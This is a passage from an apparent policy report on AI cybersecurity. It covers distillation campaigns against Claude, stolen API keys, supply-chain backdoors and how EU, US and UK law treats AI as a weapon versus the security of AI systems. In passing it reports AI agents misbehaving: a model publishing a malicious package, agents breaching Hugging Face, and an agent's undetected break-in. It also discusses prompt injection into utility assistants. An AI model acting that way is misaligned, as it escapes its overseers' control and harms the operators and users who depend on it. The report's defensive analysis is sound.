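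In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), published in February, Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. More accusations followed in a letter to US senators in June, covered by Constantin (2026) in *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running largest distillation campaign against Claude*, and in a further report in September. Exame's *Anthropic acusa modelos chineses de usar o Claude sem autorização* (2026) gives figures from the September report, and The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Accuses Chinese Models Moonshot & DeepSeek Of Secretly Routing Claude Data* gives the figures for Moonshot's later campaign. All of these figures come from Anthropic.

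| Accused company | Period | Exchanges with Claude | Fraudulent accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Disclosed in February 2026 | Over 150,000 | Part of the 24,000 |
| Moonshot AI | Disclosed in February 2026 | Over 3.4 million | Hundreds |
| MiniMax | Disclosed in February 2026 | Over 13 million | Part of the 24,000 |
| Alibaba | April to June 2026 | Nearly 29 million | 25,000 |
| Alibaba | May to July 2026 | Over 151 million | Over 3,500 |
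| Moonshot AI | May to July 2026 | Over 23 million | 5,380 |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July 2026 | Over 12 million | Not given |

The two totals for Alibaba cover overlapping months, so they can't be added together. The first campaign averaged about 1,200 exchanges per account and the second about 43,000, so a limit on each account's use would have constrained the second far more.

A single request in such a campaign can look harmless, so Anthropic recognised the campaigns by patterns across requests, such as tens of thousands of variations on one prompt arriving from hundreds of coordinated accounts. It linked them to particular companies through network addresses and other details of the requests, some of which matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, nearly half of the traffic moved to the new model within 24 hours.

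Others have made similar accusations. In a February memo to Congress, OpenAI accused DeepSeek and others of distilling its models, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic says Chinese AI firms, including DeepSeek, 'distilled' Claude* (2026). On 8 September the NSA, CISA and the FBI named the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI, according to Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026). The agencies may have relied partly on the American companies' own data, which would make their warning less independent than it appears.

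The accused companies have said little. None of the three named in February had responded publicly when TechInformed reported the accusations, and Alibaba had not answered a Chinese state newspaper's request for comment in June. *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026) quotes Tian Feng, a former dean of a research institute at the Chinese AI company SenseTime, who called the charges an attempt to hold back China's progress and pointed out that distillation is common. Anthropic agrees that it is common, but Tian's reply doesn't address the fraudulent accounts. In September, Anthropic also accused SenseTime of training on Claude transcripts that it had bought from data vendors.

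The Chinese government has been more direct. Its commerce ministry said the American agencies' accusations had no factual or legal basis and threatened countermeasures, according to The Insider's *Anthropic обнаружила 5380 фиктивных аккаунтов*. China's embassy in Washington had also denied earlier charges, according to TechRadar.

Anthropic competes with these companies and cites the campaigns when arguing for limits on selling advanced chips to China, so it has an interest in making them look important. Its account of large, coordinated use of Claude is still credible because it can see the traffic and gives specific details. It has much less evidence about how much Claude's answers improved the rivals' models, since the number of exchanges doesn't measure that. Measuring it would require training two copies of a model, one with Claude's answers and one without, and comparing them.

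The same gap affects the White House's claim that Moonshot built Kimi K3 by distilling Anthropic's Fable model. *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) reports that researchers saw no evidence for it and that some credited K3's technical innovations. Anthropic's September report, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), does mention one distillation case involving a Fable- or Mythos-class model. The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* adds that none of the campaigns targeted Mythos, so the model was presumably Fable. That would fit the White House's claim, but it doesn't show how much K3 gained from distillation.

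Anthropic also says that Moonshot secretly forwarded some of its customers' requests to Claude, almost 300,000 of them in one ten-day period, and presented the answers as Kimi's. Requests that DeepSeek forwarded in a similar way included working logins for a Russian government database. If the account is right, those customers' secrets reached a company they had never dealt with. A utility that sends plant drawings to an AI service should therefore ask which other companies receive them.

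### Compromised software and shared models

AI developers rely on code libraries that other people maintain, and a malicious update to one of them runs on every machine that installs it. The package that Mythos 5 published during Anthropic's tests ran on 15 computers, although it was public for only about an hour. A malicious update to a library that companies already trust could reach many more computers in that time, because many systems install updates automatically.

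A company can wait a week before installing new software versions, so that others have time to notice a malicious one. But the delay also leaves known flaws open, and AI can turn a published fix into an exploit in much less than a week. It makes sense to install security fixes quickly after a short test and to wait longer for new features.

Attackers have also tampered with the files around an AI tool instead of the tool itself. Help Net Security reports that a suspected North Korean group posed as recruiters to break into cryptocurrency companies in North America and Europe, then changed settings in the companies' code projects so that starting Claude Code would install a backdoor. Checking only the software that a company downloads would miss this, because a programmer who opened an altered project would be at risk even with the official version of Claude Code.

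A breach at one supplier can quickly affect many of its customers. Anthropic's September report describes criminals who broke into an online software provider and took data belonging to about 200 of its customers. In another case, an attacker who used Claude took data from thousands of a provider's customers. AI companies and their customers also use such services, though these two providers may not have made AI software.

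A model-sharing site could spread harm in the same way. An attacker could replace a popular model with a version that has a backdoor, and some file formats can also contain code that runs when someone loads the model. The July breach of Hugging Face is evidence that intruders can get into such a site, but not that they have poisoned its users' models. Users can limit the danger by choosing formats that hold only the weights and by testing each model on an isolated machine first.

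### Stolen AI accounts

A program that uses a rented model proves its identity with an access key, a long string of characters that works like a password. Anyone who copies the key can use the model at the key owner's expense. Unlike stolen weights, a stolen key leaves the developer's safeguards in place, and the developer can cancel the key.

Help Net Security reports that Mandiant responded to several cases in 2026 in which attackers broke into companies' cloud accounts to use their AI services and computing. Fraudulent charges passed $100,000 in a single day in some cases, and in the worst they reached $1 million before anyone stopped the abuse. One network of hijacked computers used leaked logins to make millions of requests in about 24 hours. Underground shops resell such access for $0.10 to $25 per million tokens.

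GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost in Zero Energy was $168 per run, so $100,000 would pay for almost 600 attempts. This figure overstates what a thief could do, because AISI had switched off the safeguards in its test. But a stolen account can remove the cost of computing as an obstacle to repeated attacks, and the developer will see the victim's name on the account, not the attacker's.

Thieves who use stolen AI keys discreetly may be more dangerous than those who run up a huge bill. According to Anthropic, affiliates of the extortion group ShinyHunters stole one victim's AI keys from its software suppliers. They used one of the keys for about three weeks in attacks on other organisations and compromised a French retail chain. A daily spending limit would stop a thief who runs up $100,000 a day, but it might miss one who stays within the victim's normal budget. To catch that thief, the company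 would also have to look for unusual locations, times and tasks.

Some thieves want computing power as well as AI models. Channel Insider describes an April intrusion in which someone used a leaked login to enter a victim's cloud account, install AI agents and request more powerful hardware. Damage could grow if a cloud provider grants such requests automatically, so a second person should have to approve large increases in computing power.

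### AI data centres as infrastructure

A data centre outage harms customers as well as the owner. An attack on the machines that run a popular model could cut off customers in several countries at once, as Anthropic's shutdown of two models did in June 2026. Security teams that use language models to sort alerts might lose access just when they need it.

Causing an outage is easier than stealing model weights, because the attacker doesn't have to copy terabytes of data or stay hidden afterwards. Data centres also depend on power and cooling equipment, much of which uses the same kinds of industrial controller as a water plant. At RAND's level 3, developers are therefore expected to secure their whole supply chain, including the air conditioners.

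Protecting the weights can make an outage last longer. At security level 5, RAND recommends putting security ahead of keeping the service running, so engineers would not be allowed to connect an outside device to the isolated network, even to fix a critical fault. That is reasonable for a dangerous model, but a hospital or utility that relies on it would have to wait for service to return.

The harm Mandiant reported from hijacked AI computing was financial. Its cases show that intruders can run their own software on rented AI machines, which is part of what a saboteur would need, but not that anyone has used this access to shut down a data centre. A thief can still interrupt one customer's service by using up that customer's quota.

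The harm from an outage depends mostly on what customers use the model for. A utility that uses an assistant to summarise manuals can go back to reading them, but one that has let the assistant take over alarm handling, and has cut the staff who used to do it, could be in trouble within minutes. A utility could keep a smaller open-weight model on its own machines as a backup, provided its staff practise using it and can also work without any model.

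### Evidence to ask for

An assessor working for a utility can check the utility's keys and fallback plans directly and ask the developer for test results, but can't inspect the developer's training cluster. The last column lists common kinds of answer that don't settle the question.

| Point | Evidence to ask for | Insufficient answer |
|---|---|---|
| Data stores | The source of each set of data, a list of who could edit it, and results from tests with planted bad data | "We filter our data" |
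| Code libraries and tools | A list of outside libraries and versions, rules for installing updates, and checks on project settings | "We use only well-known packages" |
| Training cluster | A test that starts from one employee's or agent's login, with what the tester reached and how soon staff noticed | A certificate for the company's office network |
| Weights | The number of people and programs with access, the fastest rate at which data can leave, and an outside team's results | "We meet level 3" |
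| Model's public service | The number of coordinated accounts found, how long they had operated, and which other companies receive customers' requests | The number of accounts banned |
| Model-sharing site | The exact version and format of the file, and the utility's own tests of it | The number of downloads |
| Access keys | A list of every key and who holds it, including suppliers; a spending limit; and the time taken to cancel a key in a drill | "Nobody has reported a theft" |
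| Data centre | A second location, and a record of the utility working for a full day without the model | An uptime figure from years without an attack |

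## Comparing policy attention to the two problems

A utility can ask an AI developer for evidence about its security, but it takes a law to make the developer produce any. Governments could have used the law against AI as a cyber weapon, to secure AI systems, or for both. Speeches and strategy papers are a poor guide to what they chose, because mentioning a problem costs nothing. Some kinds of attention cost more:

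- binding duties, with a penalty for anyone who ignores them
- thresholds that commit someone to act once a test result or an event crosses them
- tests whose results the public can read
- money and staff

A rule deals with AI as a weapon if it aims to stop people or agents from using a model to attack other systems. It deals with the security of AI systems if it protects a model, its training data or the systems built on it. A rule against stealing model weights does both, since it also keeps a dangerous model away from criminals.

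### What European law requires

Article 55 of the EU AI Act covers both problems. It applies to general-purpose models "with systemic risk", which in practice means the most capable ones. Providers must test these models adversarially, assess and reduce the systemic risks, report serious incidents, and give the models and their physical infrastructure "an adequate level of cybersecurity protection".

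The act's recitals explain the law without creating duties of their own. DATUREX's *Recital 110* lists disruption of critical sectors among the systemic risks. The European Commission's *Recital 115* says that protecting a model should take account of leaks, theft, unauthorised releases and attempts to bypass its safety measures.

These duties began in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. The Commission can now demand information about a model and access to it, require safeguards, order its withdrawal, or fine its provider up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover, according to its *Action Plan on Cybersecurity and Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

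Article 15 of the EU AI Act covers AI systems in use that the act classes as high-risk, including those used in critical infrastructure. The required protections, set out in the European Commission's *Article 15*, include measures against poisoned training data, poisoned components, inputs designed to cause mistakes, and attacks on confidentiality. These are most of the attacks in NIST's taxonomy. Compliance will be hard to prove because, as *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) explains, a model can behave as expected on ordinary test data and fail when someone alters the input. A supplier's accuracy figure is therefore weak evidence that its system resists attack.

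An amendment to the act, known as the AI Omnibus, took effect on 27 July 2026 and delayed this protection for plants. The National Law Review reports that the amendment moved the start date for stand-alone high-risk systems, including those in critical infrastructure, from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For AI covered by sectoral product laws, the date is 2 August 2028, according to *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, a summary by Slovenia's communications regulator, AKOS.

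A water utility might use an AI assistant to read maintenance tickets. If the assistant runs on one of the most capable models, the model's developer already has a legal duty to protect its weights. Article 15 of the EU AI Act will not require anyone to protect the assistant against tickets containing malicious instructions until December 2027, and then only if the assistant counts as high-risk. An assistant that only gives advice might not meet that condition.

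### How the EU's code of practice treats each problem

Article 55 doesn't define "adequate." Developers can rely on the European Commission's voluntary *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) to show that they comply. Those that don't follow it have to show that they comply in another adequate way.

Cyber offence is one of four risks that every signatory must consider. The code defines it as enabling large-scale, sophisticated attacks, including on critical infrastructure, for example by significantly lowering the barriers for attackers. The code lists model theft separately, among the conditions that could give rise to the four risks, along with weak infrastructure security and safeguards that an attacker can remove.

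The code nevertheless covers security in great detail. One appendix sets 25 objectives and suggests measures such as a register of every stored copy of the weights, encryption, background checks, limits on how fast a model's interface can send out data, and checks for tampering with training data. None of the 25 objectives mentions prompt injection. The code describes the outside attacker as equivalent to ten experienced professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on one operation. That is close to the criminal groups that RAND's level 3 is meant to stop, and the code cites RAND's report as relevant guidance.

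The code's rules on outside checks are stricter for dangerous capabilities than for security. Independent evaluators have to test a model's capabilities unless the model is no riskier than an earlier one or the developer can't find anyone qualified. Evaluators should get the version with the fewest safeguards, and the code describes at least 20 working days as appropriate for most tests. Outside reviews of security are needed only "if internal expertise is inadequate". A developer that considers its own security team adequate could therefore skip the outside review, although the code also calls for frequent test attacks on the developer's defences.

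Both problems have reporting deadlines. A signatory has five days to tell the Commission's AI Office that its model was involved in a serious cyberattack or that someone has taken its weights. It has two days if the model led to a "serious and irreversible" disruption of critical infrastructure. The 2015 blackout in Ukraine lasted up to six hours, so a developer could argue that a similar one was reversible and take the full five days. The deadline runs from the day the developer finds out. Anthropic didn't notice a break-in by one of its agents for at least six months, and a signatory in that position could still report on time.

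### American laws and the British code

California's SB 53 relies mainly on disclosure. Since 1 January 2026, it has required the most advanced developers to publish their safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it in September 2025, a year after he vetoed a stricter bill, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025).

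Wilson Sonsini's *California Enacts Major AI Safety Legislation for Frontier AI Developers* (2025) lists the topics a framework has to address, including how the developer secures unreleased weights against unauthorised changes or transfer. The framework must also cover how the developer manages catastrophic risks from its own internal use of a model, such as the risk that the model gets round human oversight. The California Legislature's *SB 53* also requires large developers to send summaries of their assessments of internal use to the state's Office of Emergency Services. This part of the law is unusually relevant to the Hugging Face breach, because OpenAI never meant to release the model that carried out most of the attack.

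California's penalties are much smaller than Europe's. According to Stelling and colleagues, the state can fine a developer up to $1 million for each violation of the developer's own framework, though what counts as a violation is legally unclear. It is also hard to show that a company has violated a framework that promises little. Stelling and colleagues scored twelve companies' frameworks between 8% and 34%, with a median of 18%. A company that adopted the best practice of each of its peers would score 54%, so most could promise considerably more by using practices that already exist.

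Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) argues that the California law is hard to keep up to date. The advocacy group prefers New York's RAISE Act. The version the state's legislature had passed by November 2025 required reasonable cybersecurity protections and barred companies from releasing models that pose unreasonable catastrophic risks. The final version takes effect in January 2027. The California Legislature's *California SB 53* (2025) itself acknowledges that models from smaller companies, or from behind the frontier, may one day pose catastrophic risks and need further legislation. That may happen soon, because open-weight models have been trailing the best closed ones by only months.

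The US government acted more forcefully, but against only one company. Its June 2026 directive to Anthropic limited foreign access to two powerful models but did not make AI systems harder to attack.

Britain took the opposite approach. In January 2025, more than a year before Mythos Preview, the government published its *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI*, which covers attacks on AI, including data poisoning and indirect prompt injection. The code is voluntary, though the government intended it to feed into an international standard. In the *Government response on cyber security for AI*, ministers promised separate binding requirements for the few companies that develop the most powerful systems.

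### The measures side by side

The table gives the New York law as it stood in November 2025. "Guidance" covers official documents discussed in earlier sections.

| Measure | Date and legal force | AI as a weapon | Security of AI systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | In force since August 2025, enforceable since August 2026; binding | Test models and reduce systemic risks | Protect the model and its physical infrastructure |
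| EU AI Act, Article 15 | December 2027 or August 2028; binding | Nothing specific | Resist poisoning, hostile inputs and attacks on confidentiality |
| EU code of practice | July 2025; voluntary, but one way to comply with Article 55 | Cyber offence as one of four named risks; outside tests by default | 25 security objectives; outside reviews only in some cases |
| EU action plan | July 2026; a plan | Model testing, access for defenders and faster fixes | Some guidance and research money |
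| California SB 53 | January 2026; binding | Publish a framework for catastrophic risks and report incidents | Explain how unreleased weights are secured |
| New York RAISE Act | January 2027; binding | No release of models with unreasonable catastrophic risks | Reasonable cybersecurity protections |
| US export directive | June 2026; binding on one company | Licences for foreign users | Nothing specific |
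| UK code of practice | January 2025; voluntary | Nothing specific | Guard against poisoning and prompt injection |
| US and UK guidance | 2025–2026; advice | Alerts about Siemens controllers and ARTEX | NIST's taxonomy of attacks; NCSC advice on prompt injection |
| Developers' frameworks | Since 2023; voluntary, but enforceable in California | Cyber thresholds at several companies | Protection of weights |

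For companies that develop the largest models, binding duties cover the two problems fairly evenly. Article 55 and SB 53 both require these companies to consider the harm a model could do and attacks on the model. The rules on using AI are less balanced, since none of the binding rules in the table that are already in force specifically requires a utility's AI assistant to withstand hostile text.

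Capability thresholds direct more attention to AI as a weapon than to attacks on AI systems. In a good framework, as Stelling and colleagues describe it, a company whose model reaches a dangerous level of capability must either have controls of matching strength, including protection for the model's weights, or pause. This design doesn't require any action when a less capable model is poorly secured.

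Published tests show the same imbalance. The rate at which GPT-6 Astra broke into a simulated network is public, and Anthropic has published attackers' success rates against its own agents, but almost nothing is public about how well a developer's training cluster would resist an intruder. Some of that secrecy is justified, because detailed security test results could help a thief. A developer could still publish how far the testers got and how quickly its staff noticed them.

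Funding is the hardest to compare. The European Commission's action plan counts €200 million for research and development by the end of the current EU budget period, but doesn't separate AI tools for cybersecurity from the cybersecurity of AI. By comparison, Anthropic alone offered its Glasswing partners up to $100 million in credits to look for software flaws.

### What counting provisions leaves out

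Counting provisions doesn't measure effort, and someone could make either problem look neglected by choosing what to count. Security looks neglected in Article 55, where only one of the four duties is specifically about securing the model. The code of practice gives the opposite impression, with 25 security objectives and only one entry for cyber offence. Yet one well-enforced duty to test for dangerous capabilities could occupy more people than all 25 objectives together.

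Counting rules also doesn't show whether anyone obeys them. The Commission has been able to enforce Article 55 only since August, and the small number of obligations doesn't show how many inspectors it has or what they have found. Voluntary measures are just as hard to judge from their text, since a company that follows all of Britain's code may be safer than one that complies with a binding standard only on paper.

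Finally, many provisions serve several purposes. California's reporting rules could reveal a stolen model, a cyberattack or a biological danger, but a table has to assign them to a category. A better measure would follow a few real cases, such as the Hugging Face breach, and record which rules applied, who used them and what changed as a result.

### How attention moved in 2026

Concern about AI as a weapon was growing before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April. Woodward and Rogoyski cite an NCSC report from March, which found that in eighteen months the best public models had gone from making almost no progress on a simulated attack on a company to completing more than half of it. The EU and California had also passed their laws by then. None of the general laws in the table was a response to Mythos Preview or to the Hugging Face breach.

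After Mythos Preview, governments focused on what the new models could do to other people's software and on who should have access to them. On 21 April, the EU's cybersecurity team urged defenders to adapt to AI that finds software flaws. The US export directive followed in June, reportedly because Anthropic's model could find critical flaws in every major operating system and browser.

The Commission published its action plan on 7 July, four days before OpenAI's agents first ran commands on Hugging Face's servers. The plan promises guidelines by the end of 2026 on how European organisations can get access to restricted models, and a secure platform where they can test AI for defence. It also plans an EU centre for evaluating models in 2027, because most leading evaluators are outside the EU. Only one of the plan's first six main actions touches on the security of AI systems, by promising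 guidance on integrating AI tools safely into security work. For poisoning and prompt injection, the plan refers readers to the AI Act, whose most relevant article was about to be postponed.

The breach probably did not affect the timing of that postponement, which took effect two weeks later, or of the start of enforcement under Article 55 on 2 August. A regulation takes months to negotiate, and the enforcement date was fixed long before the breach.

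The clearest effect of the breach, and of the similar cases that became known after it, was that AISI, OpenAI and Anthropic, which all run tests, tightened their controls. Official warnings, such as those about Siemens controllers in August and ARTEX in November, were still mostly about attackers. The main exception was a September statement about Chinese companies copying models, in which American intelligence agencies treated the models as something to protect.

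Woodward and Rogoyski argue that regulators drew the wrong lesson by focusing on the terms on which companies release models publicly and paying too little attention to how models are deployed and contained, which is where the July failure occurred. The table broadly supports this view, except that SB 53 does cover internal use, although it only requires developers to describe and report on their approach.

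### Is the security of AI systems neglected?

Thapa and colleagues argue that the problem is neglected at the plant level, because infrastructure operators are adopting AI faster than anyone is learning how to check it. They say existing frameworks offer useful principles but little guidance on old equipment, processes that can't stop, models that a vendor controls, and decisions where timing affects safety.

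The table supports this for systems in use but not for model weights, which have binding protection in Europe and disclosure rules in California. Even when Article 15 takes effect, it would not solve the whole problem. Thapa and colleagues describe staff who use unapproved public chatbots to troubleshoot equipment or analyse incidents, and a duty on the supplier of an approved assistant would not cover an engineer who pastes an alarm log into one of those chatbots.

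Some of the missing guidance could be fairly simple. One of the criteria Thapa and colleagues propose for judging a system is the time from detecting a failure to containing it. A regulator could test this with a drill that plants a harmless false instruction in the assistant's documents and requires the utility to disconnect the assistant within a set time of the first alert, such as ten minutes (an illustrative figure). Unlike a requirement for "appropriate" security, this test would have a clear pass or fail result.

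Others have made the opposite complaint. *Risk without borders*, an analysis from Spain's Elcano Royal Institute, tested the AI Act against malicious use of AI and found its coverage uneven. Both complaints can be right, because the Act can cover misuse unevenly and also leave an AI assistant in a control room unprotected for another year.

### Are the two problems really one?

Thapa and colleagues find the division between the two problems too coarse, and the EU's code of practice combines them. The code justifies protecting a model by the harm that could follow if someone stole it or released it without permission. This reasoning is consistent with RAND's account of what a thief gains and, on a smaller scale, with the cases of stolen access keys.

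An exemption in the code shows the limits of this view. According to an unofficial online copy, *Code of Practice* (Zacherl, 2025), a model is exempt from the security commitment if it is less capable than at least one model that anyone can download. This makes sense as a rule against misuse, because a criminal gains little by stealing a model that is worse than a free one. But a utility that uses the weaker model can still suffer if an intruder alters the model's weights or shuts down the service.

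The exemption will also cover more models over time. Open-weight models catch up with closed ones within months, while a utility may keep the same assistant for years. A developer could therefore become exempt from the security commitment while control rooms still use its model. Article 55 would still require the developer to protect the model, but the most detailed description of that duty would no longer apply.

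Measures against one problem can make the other worse. When the American directive led Anthropic to disable two models, any security teams that relied on them lost access, as they would have if an attack had taken the service down. The Commission's planned guidelines are supposed to include emergency measures for the next time a company or a foreign government withdraws a model.

The two problems overlap. Model theft and account hijacking belong to both, and a strong rule against either will reduce misuse. Prompt injection against a control-room assistant is different because the attacker doesn't need a powerful model. The damage comes from the assistant's bad advice, so restricting access to such models would not prevent it.

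### Does AI distract from ordinary security?

A third view is that governments should worry less about AI and more about passwords and patches. Woodward and Rogoyski come closest to this view among the sources considered here. They want continued investment in basic cyber resilience and suspect that AI companies use alarming announcements partly to promote their products. But they don't dismiss the danger from AI, and they expect dependence on foreign models to become a serious weakness.

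European law addresses ordinary cybersecurity more strongly than either AI problem. The NIS2 Directive sets basic cybersecurity duties for 18 sectors, including energy, drinking water and wastewater. Banks and other financial firms have a separate law. From 11 December 2027, the Cyber Resilience Act will fully apply to hardware and software sold in the EU, and makers will have to manage security flaws throughout a product's life. That requirement could do more to protect future industrial controllers than any rule about AI, though the controllers already in plants will stay in service for years.

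The Commission agrees that the basics matter "now more than ever". Its plan for AI includes quicker patching and help for the volunteers who maintain open-source software. It cites a report that about 80% of codebases in critical infrastructure industries contain a high-risk or critical flaw. Fixing those flaws would help against attackers with or without AI, so here worry about AI seems to have brought attention to ordinary security. In the plan, the Commission also tells member states to put NIS2 into national law "as a matter of urgency", which suggests that some had not yet done so.

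Distraction is more plausible inside a small utility. If its only technician has 100 hours a year for security and spends 30 on questionnaires about AI, that technician has 30 fewer hours for changing factory-set passwords. A table of laws can't show whether this is happening. A regulator could find out by asking a sample of utilities how many hours they spent on AI rules and which repairs they put off as a result. The answers would be most useful before December 2027, when Article 15 adds to the work.
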